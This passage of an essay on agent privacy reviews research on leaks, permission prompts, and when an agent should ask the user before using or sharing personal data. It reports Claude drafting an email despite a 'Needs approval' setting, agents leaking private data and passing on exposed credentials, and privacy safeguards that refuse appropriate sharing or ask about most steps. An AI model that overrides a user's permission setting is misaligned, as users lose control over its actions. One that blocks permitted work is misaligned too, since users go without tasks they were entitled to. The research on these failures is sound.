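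*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) adds a longer planning process before the agent acts. In the first step, triage, a model rates the sensitivity of each piece of data and looks for data moving between contexts, such as from a family matter to a public post. A planner then splits the task into steps and the data into small blocks. It records who created each block, in what setting and for what purpose, and what each recipient probably already knows.

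Next, PrivacyFlow simulates what each recipient could infer by combining the planned message with that background knowledge. In a pilot study, a meeting agenda mentioned procedure "deviations" and "remediation actions", which revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. A filter for the word "audit" would have let the agenda through. PrivacyFlow treats such an inference as another piece of data and checks every flow against the norms of the data's original setting. It then allows the action, blocks it or consults the user. It can also send the plan back for revision, preferably to leave data out, or otherwise to make the data vaguer or mask it.

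To test this, Staab and colleagues built PrivacyBench, which has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. In each sequence, an agent handles four to eight related tasks using a user's email, calendar and notes while new messages arrive. Every sensitive fact has a hidden list of people who may know it, and the agent can complete every task without telling anyone else. A sequence passes on privacy only if a language model judge finds no leak in any of its tasks.

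| Model | Sequences without a leak, ordinary agent | With PrivacyFlow | Usefulness, ordinary agent (0–1) | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.846 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.922 | 0.766 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.902 | 0.716 |

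Instructing three of the models to protect the user's privacy changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. The planning process clearly adds protection that an instruction does not. However, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, it made each sequence take about 3.9 times as long and use 2.9 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

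Staab and colleagues examined 200 of the remaining failures with that model and traced 63% to planning and 27% to triage. In about half, the planner had chosen more revealing content than the task needed, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a ZIP code. The inference simulation cannot correct an earlier bad sensitivity rating. If triage treats Ana's Thursday address as an ordinary location, the later phases start from that mistake.

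### Labels that follow the data

In PrivacyFlow, the agent that carries out the plan can still depart from it, because no code enforces the list of approved data. Information-flow control uses ordinary software to enforce the restriction. Each piece of data carries a provenance label, which records its source and allowed uses, and the software checks the label before any data leaves the system.

The difficult part is labelling a mixture. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the default for data z derived from x and y is:

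ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔ denotes the join, which keeps the restrictions of both labels. If each label lists the people who may read something, the join is the intersection of the lists. Suppose Ana's partner and manager may both see her Thursday calendar entry, but only her partner may see her payments. A sentence based on the entry and the payments can go to her partner but not her manager. The same rule could apply to purposes. If the calendar's label allows only scheduling and the bank's allows only budgeting, the intersection is empty, and using the two together needs a new approval.

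*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FlowSeal that uses such labels. FlowSeal can get information about who owns data and who may access it from existing sources, such as an email's sender field or a document's access list, so the model doesn't have to guess whose data it is handling. A summary of two records needs authorisation for both. Code outside the model checks every outgoing message, even if the model has misunderstood the task.

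Joining two labels keeps their existing restrictions but adds no new ones. If all staff may see a list of names and a list of salaries, the intersection of permitted readers is still all staff, so the joined label would let an agent send them a list matching names to salaries. Labels stop the message about Ana's clinic only because her manager was already barred from seeing her payments. A link between two open records is protected only if somebody writes a rule for it or a model recognises it.

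Labels can also block too much. Suppose Ana asked about her spending earlier in the conversation, so her payments are still in the context window when she asks to move the meeting. Everything the model writes then inherits the bank's restrictions, even a message that only asks to move the meeting to Friday. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Passing labels through a language model accurately is an open problem, so for now software has to assume that the output depends on every input. The paper suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source.

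Arranging tools better somewhat reduces the loss of usefulness. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of agent systems and found that some structural features correlated with this loss as strongly as 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match in rank. But they conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss, and that systems also need declassification, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines as the release of restricted data when a policy authorises it.

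FlowSeal gives this job to a separate language model, which receives only the relevant protected records and the proposed message, and outputs either "safe" or "blocked". A request for Friday should pass, because it reveals nothing about Ana's payments. A request for Fridays until March is harder to judge, because the agent may have got the end date from its guess about her treatment. Shim and colleagues prove that, under their rules, protected data can reach an unauthorised recipient only if this checker makes a mistake. The system therefore still depends on a model's judgement, but the checker's question is much narrower than the agent's task of managing Ana's day.

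### Memory kept apart by context

Separating memories can keep an agent from combining some facts. Assistants often paste everything they remember about a user into the model's context as one flat list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model sort the memories into areas of life, such as health, finance, employment and schedule, and put a heading above each group. They tested seven models on 200 cases in which a memory from one area could wrongly affect an answer about another.

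With flat lists, the models made this error in 56.2% of cases on average. When the sorting model could add its own categories, the rate fell by 8.8 percentage points, and the models became slightly better at using relevant memories. This improvement is easy to make but small, because the model could still read everything under every heading.

Hannoon and colleagues also tried removing memories that didn't closely match the request. This reduced the error rate to 24.4%, but the assistant's rate of failing to use helpful memories rose from 23.3% to 71.3%.

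Headings worked worst when a memory belonged to more than one area, as Ana's clinic visits do. A model given only a street address and a time would file the visits under "schedule", which the agent checks first when it moves a meeting.

An agent can also carry information between tasks by routes that nobody planned as memory, so separate memory for each task does little good if the agents share a folder. KC and colleagues describe a security test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents left notes in a shared storage service. Agents working on other tasks found the notes and passed on exposed credentials.

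In systems that serve several users, *PiSAs* (2026) found that partitions and memory-based fixes shifted violations elsewhere rather than eliminating them. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that violations rose as office assistants and other agents accumulated memories, but that a small monitor could predict most of them from what the agent had just retrieved, before it wrote anything. That is also a good time to run the novelty check, because the agent is about to put records from different services into the same text.

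### Tests of disclosure

An agent makes a disclosure error when it gives information to someone who should not have it. It makes a combination error when it joins data that no approved use allows it to join, even if nobody else sees the result. If Ana's agent kept a private note about her treatment, it would make only a combination error. PrivacyBench measures disclosure. Its judges look at what the agent sends or changes, and deliberately ignore reasoning that never reaches a recipient.

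*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) also measures disclosure by assistants with long memories. It uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each about matters such as health, money and legal trouble. Models wrote messages on each person's behalf to landlords, employers, doctors and others. A fact counted as violated if the model revealed it, in any of five attempts at a task, to a recipient who should not have received it.

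GPT-4o wrongly revealed 14.8% of the facts, GPT-5 25.1% and Qwen-3 32B 69.1%. GPT-4o did best partly because it shared less overall, including only 43.9% of the facts its tasks required, against 56.6% for GPT-5. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after forty. Running the same prompts five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because GPT-5 revealed different facts each time. A user who checked one harmless draft would therefore have had little assurance that the next would be harmless too.

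The models often shared information on the right subject but in the wrong amount of detail. Writing to a college's financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of those it didn't. A rule that let the agent discuss "finance" with the office would not have stopped it from sharing the unneeded facts. In another example, a model gave a divorce case number to a company's benefits coordinator.

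Those models are more than a year old, and training has since improved results on the same test. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model inappropriately disclosed about 26% of facts over 48 tasks, but less than 5% after it was trained to recognise which disclosures fit a context. However, *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be helpful could make it worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones, so that it might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer who updates an assistant to be more helpful therefore needs to test its privacy again.

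*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents running newer models in October 2026, using 936 tasks across eleven applications, including Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and PayPal. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a manager an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The surrounding software also mattered, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw.

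These results come from a stress test and don't estimate how often agents leak in daily use. Guo and colleagues reworded instructions to make leaks more likely, and kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in almost all of these tasks, but in only about one in ten on PrivacyBench. The comparison between agents is more informative than any single rate.

The agents leaked credit-card details 17.1% of the time, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. They leaked medical records less often than most other data, and they leaked more often from the calendar than from any other application. In Ana's case, an agent might therefore protect a document headed "fertility treatment" and still send a Thursday appointment at the clinic's address, because it looks like a booking.

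### Tests of combination

Qiao and colleagues come closer to testing combination. Each of their 1,000 cases has a sensitive conclusion that no single tool's result supports, but that some set of two or more results does. The agent needs all the relevant tools to finish the task, but the task never requires the conclusion. The agent clearly has permission to read each source, and only the type of information in the conclusion is new, so the definition of novelty must cover information types as well as sources.

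Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Qiao and colleagues then turned on step-by-step reasoning in four of the models and read the reasoning text that the providers exposed. The conclusion appeared in that text in 82.4% of cases and in the final answer in 81.4%. Reading the reasoning text is the closest any of these tests comes to observing the combination itself, but a model may draw a conclusion without writing it down. The test also did not cover what agents saved to memory. Additional training helped more than instructions alone, which helped little.

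*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests six memory systems on 288 cases in which the whole history reveals a sensitive link but no single conversation does. For example, a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. A later conversation includes a public directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The agent then gets an ordinary request, such as making a packing list for the appointment.

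When a small Qwen model wrote the answers, the agents stated the full link in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when the model could read all the original conversations. Some of the lower rates were due more to missing details than to agents withholding the link, because several systems had lost the service, place or date. But each system also led to some disclosures that did not occur with the full history, so the way a memory system rewrites and links records can make a secret easier to state.

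In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the service, place and date in the records but replaced the shared names and codes that connected them to one person. With a memory system called MemGPT, disclosures fell from 15.0% to 1.9%. Since the facts themselves remained, most of the danger had come from the links between them. A filter that searches each record for sensitive words would treat both versions the same.

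This test, too, counts a combination only when the answer states it. An agent that inferred the counselling programme and saved it for next month without mentioning it would get a perfect score. *Agents That Know Too Much* reports a related gap, that no test available by June 2026 followed an agent through databases, tools, memory and messages to other agents in one task with a stated privacy policy. An agent could pass a database test and a memory test and still leak a value while moving it between the two.

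A better test of how agents combine data would give the agent a list of approved uses and inspect its saved notes and retrieved records as well as its messages. It would also include harmless and welcome combinations, such as the fraud warning, so that an agent could not score well by refusing to combine any data.

### What detection cannot settle

An agent can judge a combination only from what it knows. It may not know that Ana told her manager about the treatment over lunch, or that the manager and the personnel officer are friends. PrivacyFlow estimates each recipient's background knowledge, but only from the user's accounts. One of its failures was a plan to tell a hospital's billing department about a "medical hardship". The phrase is vague to most people, but the hospital could match it with the patient's clinical records.

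People also disagree about what is appropriate, and the tests mostly leave out the cases they disagree on. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label each fact while playing people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and scored only the facts on which all three agreed. Guo and colleagues used a similar rule. This makes the violations they count more convincing, but it excludes cases such as whether to tell a manager that an absence is "medical". Some employees would want that and others would hate it, so a model with a perfect score could still guess wrong about what Ana would want.

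Caution can stop an agent from completing a task properly even when there is nothing to protect. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow fixed 382 leaks and introduced 57, but it also caused 240 new task failures. In 201 of those, neither the ordinary agent nor PrivacyFlow had leaked anything. Usually the agent had acted but left out something the task needed. The loss was greater when Yang and colleagues masked personal details in one memory system. Disclosures fell from 13.9% to zero, but task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2%.

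An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by consulting the user, but if its detector marks every case as uncertain, the agent will ask about all of them. In the PrivacyFlow tests, GPT-5.4 consulted a simulated user in 89.4% of its steps and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 3.1%. The simulated user approved most plans, so the results don't show how a real person would respond to so many questions.

The detector can itself become a privacy problem. To find out that Ana's Thursday address and her payments together reveal fertility treatment, a program has to compare them, which produces a conclusion she may not have wanted anyone to draw. FlowSeal's checker receives the full text of the relevant protected records. Its one-word answer limits what it discloses, but the company running it could still keep the records. A provider can reduce this risk by running the checker on the user's device or by deleting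 its inputs and reasoning immediately.

An agent can also check the data's sources and recipients before it reads any content. Moving the Thursday meeting requires only the calendar and the chat, so software can block access to the bank records for that task without reading what Ana's payments were for.

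## When and how an agent should ask

When an agent notices that a task would combine a user's data in a new way, it can go ahead, do the task without some of the data, or ask the user. Asking interrupts the user, who may approve the request without reading it, so it may not be the most respectful option. Many tasks can be done just as well with less data.

An agent can leave information out by suppression, which drops a detail, or by generalisation, which makes it vaguer. If Ana's agent asks for Friday without giving a reason, it suppresses the clinic. If it writes that she has "an appointment", it generalises. *Say Something Else* (2026) discusses both methods and argues that an agent must judge how much information is enough for a message's purpose, because fixed filters and predefined lists of secrets cannot cover every context. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*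 suggests that, for some tasks, the agent could enter a dummy value in place of a detail such as a child's name. A dummy value wouldn't be suitable for Ana's manager, because a made-up excuse would be a lie told in her name.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose there is a probability p that Ana would object to a use of her data if she thought about it properly, and that going ahead against her wishes would do harm H. If she would not object, leaving the data out costs her L, the benefit she misses. A question costs her c in attention, and q is the chance that she approves by mistake something she would object to. The expected costs are:

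- proceed: pH
- leave out: (1 − p)L
- ask: c + qpH

The agent should take the option with the lowest expected loss among those it is entitled to take. The formula for asking assumes that the agent leaves the data out if Ana refuses and that she never refuses by mistake.

The numbers below are invented. One unit is the nuisance of a single question, so c is 1, and q is 10%.

| Use | p | H | L | Proceed | Leave out | Ask |
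|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the manager about the clinic | 90% | 1,000 | 5 | 900 | 0.5 | 91 |
| Say the appointment is medical, after the manager insists on a reason | 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 21 |
| Warn Ana about the invoice with a changed account number | 2% | 10 | 500 | 0.2 | 490 | 1 |

The agent should leave the clinic out of its first message. Mentioning it might persuade the manager a little faster, but Ana would probably mind a great deal. Leaving it out is better than asking Ana, even if she reads every question with perfect care, because the question alone is a loss of 1 and leaving the clinic out is a loss of 0.5.

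If the manager replies that the meeting can't move without a good reason, Ana may now prefer to say that her appointment is medical, or to miss the appointment. The agent can't tell which, so it should ask. It should warn her about the invoice without asking first, since asking permission to compare the invoice with her earlier payments would delay the warning for almost no gain.

The rule includes the words "entitled to take" because weighing expected harm alone could override Ana's consent. If L were large enough, the calculation would favour telling her manager about the treatment while she was under anaesthetic and couldn't answer. A disclosure that needs her consent still needs it when the expected harm is small, so the agent may only leave the information out or ask her. It may proceed without asking if her request or an earlier approval covers the use, or if the use wouldn't wrong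 her. It may therefore run the invoice check without asking, because she connected her bank so that the agent could look after her money.

Whoever sets these numbers has a stake in them. A provider that wants its agent to seem clever may overestimate what users lose when the agent leaves something out. A provider that fears complaints may make the agent ask about everything.

### Why frequent questions stop working

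The case for asking depends on a low q, the share of things Ana would object to that she mistakenly approves. When the manager insists on a reason, asking is better than omission only if q is below about half. Frequent prompts tend to raise q.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure cited by the blog tianpan.co (2026). Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The blog compares this to what happened with cookie banners and browser security warnings, and argues that better wording can't fix it.

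A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests may have been fine. If an agent asked Ana 40 questions a day and she had a real objection to one a week, she would approve 279 out of 280 even if she read them all. But few people would keep reading closely after the first hundred, and the question that mattered would look like the others.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permissions. The researchers tried six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts. Users' answers could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. But no design worked best everywhere, and they concluded that designers have to allow for fatigue. Because the users were simulated, the study can show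 what happens if people tire of prompts, but not how quickly real people tire of them.

### How products asked in mid-2026

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. In late May and early June 2026, they also tested five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser.

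Every system tested except ChatGPT's agent mode asked for approval of individual actions at least some of the time. The ChatGPT chatbot asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and the testers found no way to turn this off or to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the browser, which ChatGPT used to do things that needed approval in the chatbot, such as opening Gmail. ChatGPT could therefore ask too often or not at all, depending on the mode.

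Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. When the testers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The testers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

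Claude's inference was partly reasonable, because the testers had asked for an email and that request implies permission to draft one. But a user who selects "Needs approval" has asked for a prompt even when her request implies permission, and a guess about what she wants shouldn't override that setting. An unwanted draft does little harm because she can delete it, but she couldn't take back a message that an agent sent to her manager on the same reasoning.

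Revoking permission could be difficult too. Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, she could not withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions still had it when she reopened them. The only lasting remedies Michael and Roesner found were operating system controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. Codex let users turn on automatic review by a language model, but only for all tools in a session at once, so they could not turn it on for a calendar and leave it off for a bank.

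The commercial agents still handled revocation better than most of the research proposals. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others learn from a user's choices but give her no way to undo what they learned. Only one of the 21 accounts for a user who may want to keep data from the agent's own provider, as Ana might if her provider stored its conclusions about her health.

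OpenAI has since launched its dots, whose Custom Rules and login approvals give users more control than agent mode's browser did in June. Commercial agents change quickly, so Claude may now handle drafts differently too.

### Rules that users write in advance

In principle, standing rules should settle many questions at once. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

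One group approved or denied every action. Another decided only on actions that a language model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on everything and 54% for those who had help from the model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the gap between the rule-writers and those who decided on everything remained statistically reliable. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. When they were then prompted about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them.

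For the rule on private information, 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every unrequested reading of private data without hindering any assigned task. When the assistant then asked those 23 people to let it read their private messages, 17 approved.

Some approvals contradicted what the same people had said earlier. Before the simulated day began, participants had considered examples of what an assistant might do. In 56 cases, a prompt asked rule-writers to approve an unrequested action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. If q were that high for Ana, about 43%, the loss from asking her about the medical appointment would be about 87 instead of 21, only slightly less than the 100 for leaving it out.

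The results don't support a simple explanation based on fatigue, because the group with the most prompts, 18 each, approved the smallest share of unrequested actions. But the study took about eleven minutes, which may be too short for people to tire. The rule-writers saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them, so the groups' approval rates are not strictly comparable. No real money or messages were at stake, and the four categories were broad enough that "ask" was a sensible answer for some people. Yan could not establish why the rule-writers approved so much.

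Writing rules reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time. All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control. A provider therefore can't use people's sense of control as proof that a permission screen protects them.

### Predicting the user's answer

An agent could ask less often if it could predict the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, the November 2025 study in which people imagined training an assistant, used participants' answers to build such a predictor. It gave a language model each person's earlier choices and added recommendations based on people who had chosen similarly.

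The predictor predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it was limited to high-confidence predictions, but those covered only about a quarter of the requests. An agent relying only on those predictions would still have to ask about the other requests or leave the data out.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. People granted permission in 69% of the test decisions, so a program that always predicted "yes" would have been right that often. With no history of a person's choices, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. A history of one to four queries raised this to 77.7%, so asking a few questions early can improve accuracy considerably. The test counted only "always share" and "never share" answers, leaving out requests to be asked next time, which are the cases where an agent most needs help.

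Prediction worked badly for people whose choices varied by area of life. One participant was generally willing to share data about health, travel and the home, but not about finance, shopping or social life. The predictor was right about this person only 49% of the time. Ana may also have different preferences for her clinic, her bank and her office.

Even an accurate prediction is only presumed consent, which is enough for withholding data. If the predictor predicts that Ana would refuse, the agent can leave the clinic out without asking her. But a confident prediction that she would agree doesn't permit the agent to tell her manager, because the choice is hers and she hasn't made it. The predictor also predicted "yes" in 15.2% of the cases where people had said "never".

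### What an answer can clear up

An agent may be unsure what is appropriate because it lacks a fact that the user could supply in a few words. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) studies how much such facts help. In its example, an insurance agent asks her assistant to send a client's insurance details to a coworker on Slack. Sending them is appropriate if the coworker is looking after the client while she is on leave, but not if he wants to gossip.

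One study took two existing sets of inappropriate disclosures and added a matching appropriate version of each, for a total of 1,526 cases. Three models from early 2025 judged whether sharing was acceptable. On the larger set, with a neutral prompt, the models approved only 63% to 76% of the appropriate disclosures. Telling them to consider privacy norms made them more cautious. On the smaller set, this instruction cut the share of appropriate disclosures that Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved from 75% to 33%, although the model already rejected nearly all of the inappropriate ones without it.

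The researchers then built a framework called CAMBER, which adds details to a case to imitate the clarifications an agent might get from a user or a database. They found nine kinds of assumption in the models' explanations and generated details to replace each kind. The details covered, among other things, whether the person concerned had consented, what the information was for and whether the recipient was authorised.

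Adding details unrelated to privacy barely helped. On the larger set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score stayed at 77% with those details, but rose to 91% on average with the nine kinds of detail, and to 95% with details about consent. An F1 score is high only if a model both approves appropriate sharing and avoids approving inappropriate sharing. On that set, details about consent helped each of the three models more than any other kind.

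These gains are close to the most a question could achieve, because CAMBER generated each clarification to fit the answer the dataset counted as correct. Real users may give vague or mistaken answers, or not reply. A detail such as "the client did not agree to sharing" also nearly states the verdict, so it is unsurprising that it helped.

In the experiment, the models' own explanations were a poor guide to what to ask, since clarifying the assumption a model had mentioned helped no more than clarifying a different one. The most ambiguous part of a case was usually the transmission principle, the terms on which information is shared. Muse also got these terms wrong when it gave a buyer Matt Robb's address before Robb had agreed to a time. An agent that is unsure should therefore ask whether the user wants the information shared, and on what terms, rather than ask her to confirm the type of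 data.

### A good question for Ana

Suppose Ana's manager has insisted on a reason, and the agent has already connected her Thursday address with her payments. A bad question would be "Allow your assistant to use connected apps to improve scheduling?", with buttons marked "Always allow" and "Not now". Ana might think of her calendar and press "Always allow". The question doesn't mention her health, her bank or her manager, and "Not now" suggests the agent will keep asking until she agrees.

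A better question would be:

> Your manager wants to know why you can't meet on Thursday. May I say that you have a medical appointment? I worked this out from your calendar and bank payments. Your manager would see it in the work chat, and your company may keep the message. Your answer applies only to this reply. If you say no, I'll write that you have another commitment.

Ana can see which information would leave her accounts, where it came from, what it is for and who would receive it. Mentioning the bank may unsettle her, but otherwise she would have no way to discover that the agent had used her payments, or to tell it to stop. The wording also lets her correct a wrong guess before her manager reads it.

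The consequence of refusing matters as much as the rest. If the agent would abandon the task when Ana said no, she might agree just to get the meeting moved. If it has a reasonable fallback, such as saying she's busy, she loses only the extra persuasiveness of the medical reason. The buttons should be equally easy to press and labeled with what each choice does, such as "Say it's medical" and "Say I'm busy".

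Silence should count as a refusal. Yan suggests that for reversible actions, an agent could start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. That would suit adding an event to Ana's calendar, but it would be wrong for a message telling her manager about her health, because she might be in the clinic with her phone off and couldn't take the message back.

The question is long, and Ana wouldn't read six like it every day. The agent could show the request and the buttons first, with the sources and other details underneath. If it hadn't yet looked at her bank records, it could do better by asking, "Your manager wants a reason. What should I say?" Ana would have to type a few words, but the agent wouldn't need to infer anything about her health.

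### When to ask

When a user first connects a service, they don't yet have a particular task in mind. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* notes that permissions granted at installation rely on an app's needs being known beforehand, whereas an agent's needs emerge as it works. When Ana connected her bank in January, a question about disclosing fertility treatment would have made no sense to her. But connection is a good time to ask about the provider's own purposes, such as training, because the provider knows them in advance. Ana could also set broad bans then, such as one on sending health information to anyone at work.

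The request that starts a task can itself serve as permission if the software interprets it narrowly. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues criticise OAuth for authorising a whole type of operation, such as making transfers, when the user wants one transfer of $100 to Bob. In their system, submitting a task authorises only the specific operations it implies. The agent then needs to ask Ana only before doing something she has not plainly requested.

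If an agent asks the first time it needs a particular combination of data, the user has a real case to judge. When she asks whether she can afford a week in Lisbon, for example, she can easily understand a note that the agent will check her bank balance against her calendar. One approval is probably enough for similar trips, since only she sees the result.

An agent should usually ask the user each time before disclosing their health, debt or job search, because the right answer depends on the recipient and on what has happened since the user last answered. These disclosures should be rare if the agent shares only what a task needs, so asking about each one won't exhaust the user.

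### Standing rules and their expiry

Suppose Ana allows the reply about a medical appointment. The agent could treat her answer as covering only that message, all Thursday appointments until March, or anything her manager might ask about her health. A broader rule means fewer questions for Ana, but it is more likely to cover something she never considered. One of the assistants in Janus turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan reports that its tests with simulated users showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

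Yan suggests that the agent wait for a pattern and then offer a narrower rule for the user to confirm. For example, after the user approves several messages to one person, the agent could propose to stop asking about messages to that person but keep asking about new recipients. For Ana, the rule would also have to limit the subject, because ten approved messages to her manager about meeting times are no evidence that she would allow one about her treatment.

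Software can also help write the rule. With *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, a user can type a request to grant access to her calendar for July. A language model turns this into a formal permission, which she can review and change before it takes effect. The month gives the rule a natural end date.

A permission should expire when its task ends, on a stated date, or when the kind of data changes. If Ana approved the use of her payments for scheduling before her treatment began, the agent should suspend that permission at her first payment to a clinic until she confirms it, even if its end date is months away.

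Bans should last longer than permissions. If a permission expires too early, the agent asks one unnecessary question, but if a ban on telling Ana's colleagues about her health expires without her noticing, the agent may tell one of them. A ban can also become out of date, for example if Ana has told the whole office, but keeping it usually just makes a message more discreet than necessary.

### Withdrawing permission after an inference

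By the time Ana disconnects her bank, the agent may have saved a note that she is in treatment, booked Fridays until March because of it, and told her manager that her appointments are medical. Disconnecting stops the agent from reading new payments through that connection. The provider can delete the note, but her manager will still know that the appointments are medical. The provider can leave the bookings in place, since they reveal little and cancelling them would cause Ana more trouble.

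The provider needs a record of where the note came from in order to find it. If a provenance label listed the calendar and the bank, software could find every conclusion that relied on the bank and delete it when Ana disconnected her bank account. Without a label, an entry such as "prefers Fridays until March" would look like something she had said.

Deleting a conclusion may not be enough if its sources remain. Suppose Ana keeps both services connected and tells the agent to forget about her treatment. The next time she asks about her spending, the agent could read the payments and draw the same conclusion. The agent needs a rule against doing so, but "do not infer that Ana is having fertility treatment" would record the secret. A general ban on inferring anything about her health from her payments would not reveal the treatment, but it would also prevent some useful reminders, perhaps about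 an unpaid prescription.

Overlapping permissions also make access harder to revoke. In *AC4A*, two permissions can cover the same data, so removing one may not end the access, and the user has to keep track of the overlaps. A better "Disconnect" button would list what the agent could still reach by other routes and which notes and sessions it would keep. Michael and Roesner's experience with Claude Cowork shows why the list should include old sessions.

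### Questions that give away a secret

A notification reading "May I tell your manager about your fertility treatment?" could appear on Ana's laptop while she is sharing her screen with her manager. Any other agent with access to her notifications could also read the question, as Muse did with Signal messages. The notification should say only that the agent has a question, and the app should show the details after she unlocks it. The agent also shouldn't ask in the work chat, where her employer may keep a copy.

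The agent can reveal information by pausing. If it tells the manager that it is checking whether Ana wants to share the reason, the manager learns that she may have something to hide. The agent should either wait without explanation or use the same neutral reply it gives for ordinary delays.

Asking the person the information is about can reveal just as much. If the agent asked Ana's brother for permission to tell their parents about his debts, he would learn that it had worked them out from his sister's accounts. The agent can avoid both the disclosure and the question by leaving the debts out.

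An agent can even reveal something new to the user by asking a question. Suppose the agent guesses from a pharmacy receipt and a gap in Ana's health app that she is pregnant, and asks whether her manager should know. She may not know yet, and the guess may be wrong. The agent should not mention pregnancy unless she does.

### Whose job it is to decide

Asking can shift a company's work onto its users. Solove's criticism of privacy self-management applies even when the agent words its questions well. Yan's results are also discouraging, because people approved most of what their own rules sent back to them for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports the argument that current designs leave users with either approval fatigue or agents that nobody controls. A click may also protect the company more than the user, as when Robb complained about the stranger at his door and Meta could point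 to "Allow Always".

The opposing view is that only the user knows enough to decide. Ana's accounts don't show that she told her manager everything over lunch, or that she stopped trusting him last week. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, found that language models alone are not enough for decisions about sharing data. An agent that never asked would have to follow the average person's preferences or its provider's.

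The objection about burden is convincing for questions that Ana can't answer any better than the company can. She can't judge whether a new tool is secure, or what the provider might later infer from a year of payments. The company should settle those questions itself, using cautious defaults, and shouldn't ask her to approve a practice that it couldn't otherwise defend. But she knows whom she has told and whom she trusts, and can answer questions about that in a few seconds.

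Even then, the provider should remain responsible for how the agent asked. If Ana approves a disclosure by mistake, the provider should be able to show that it told her in the prompt what her manager would learn. Otherwise, the record of her click is little evidence that she consented to what the agent sent.
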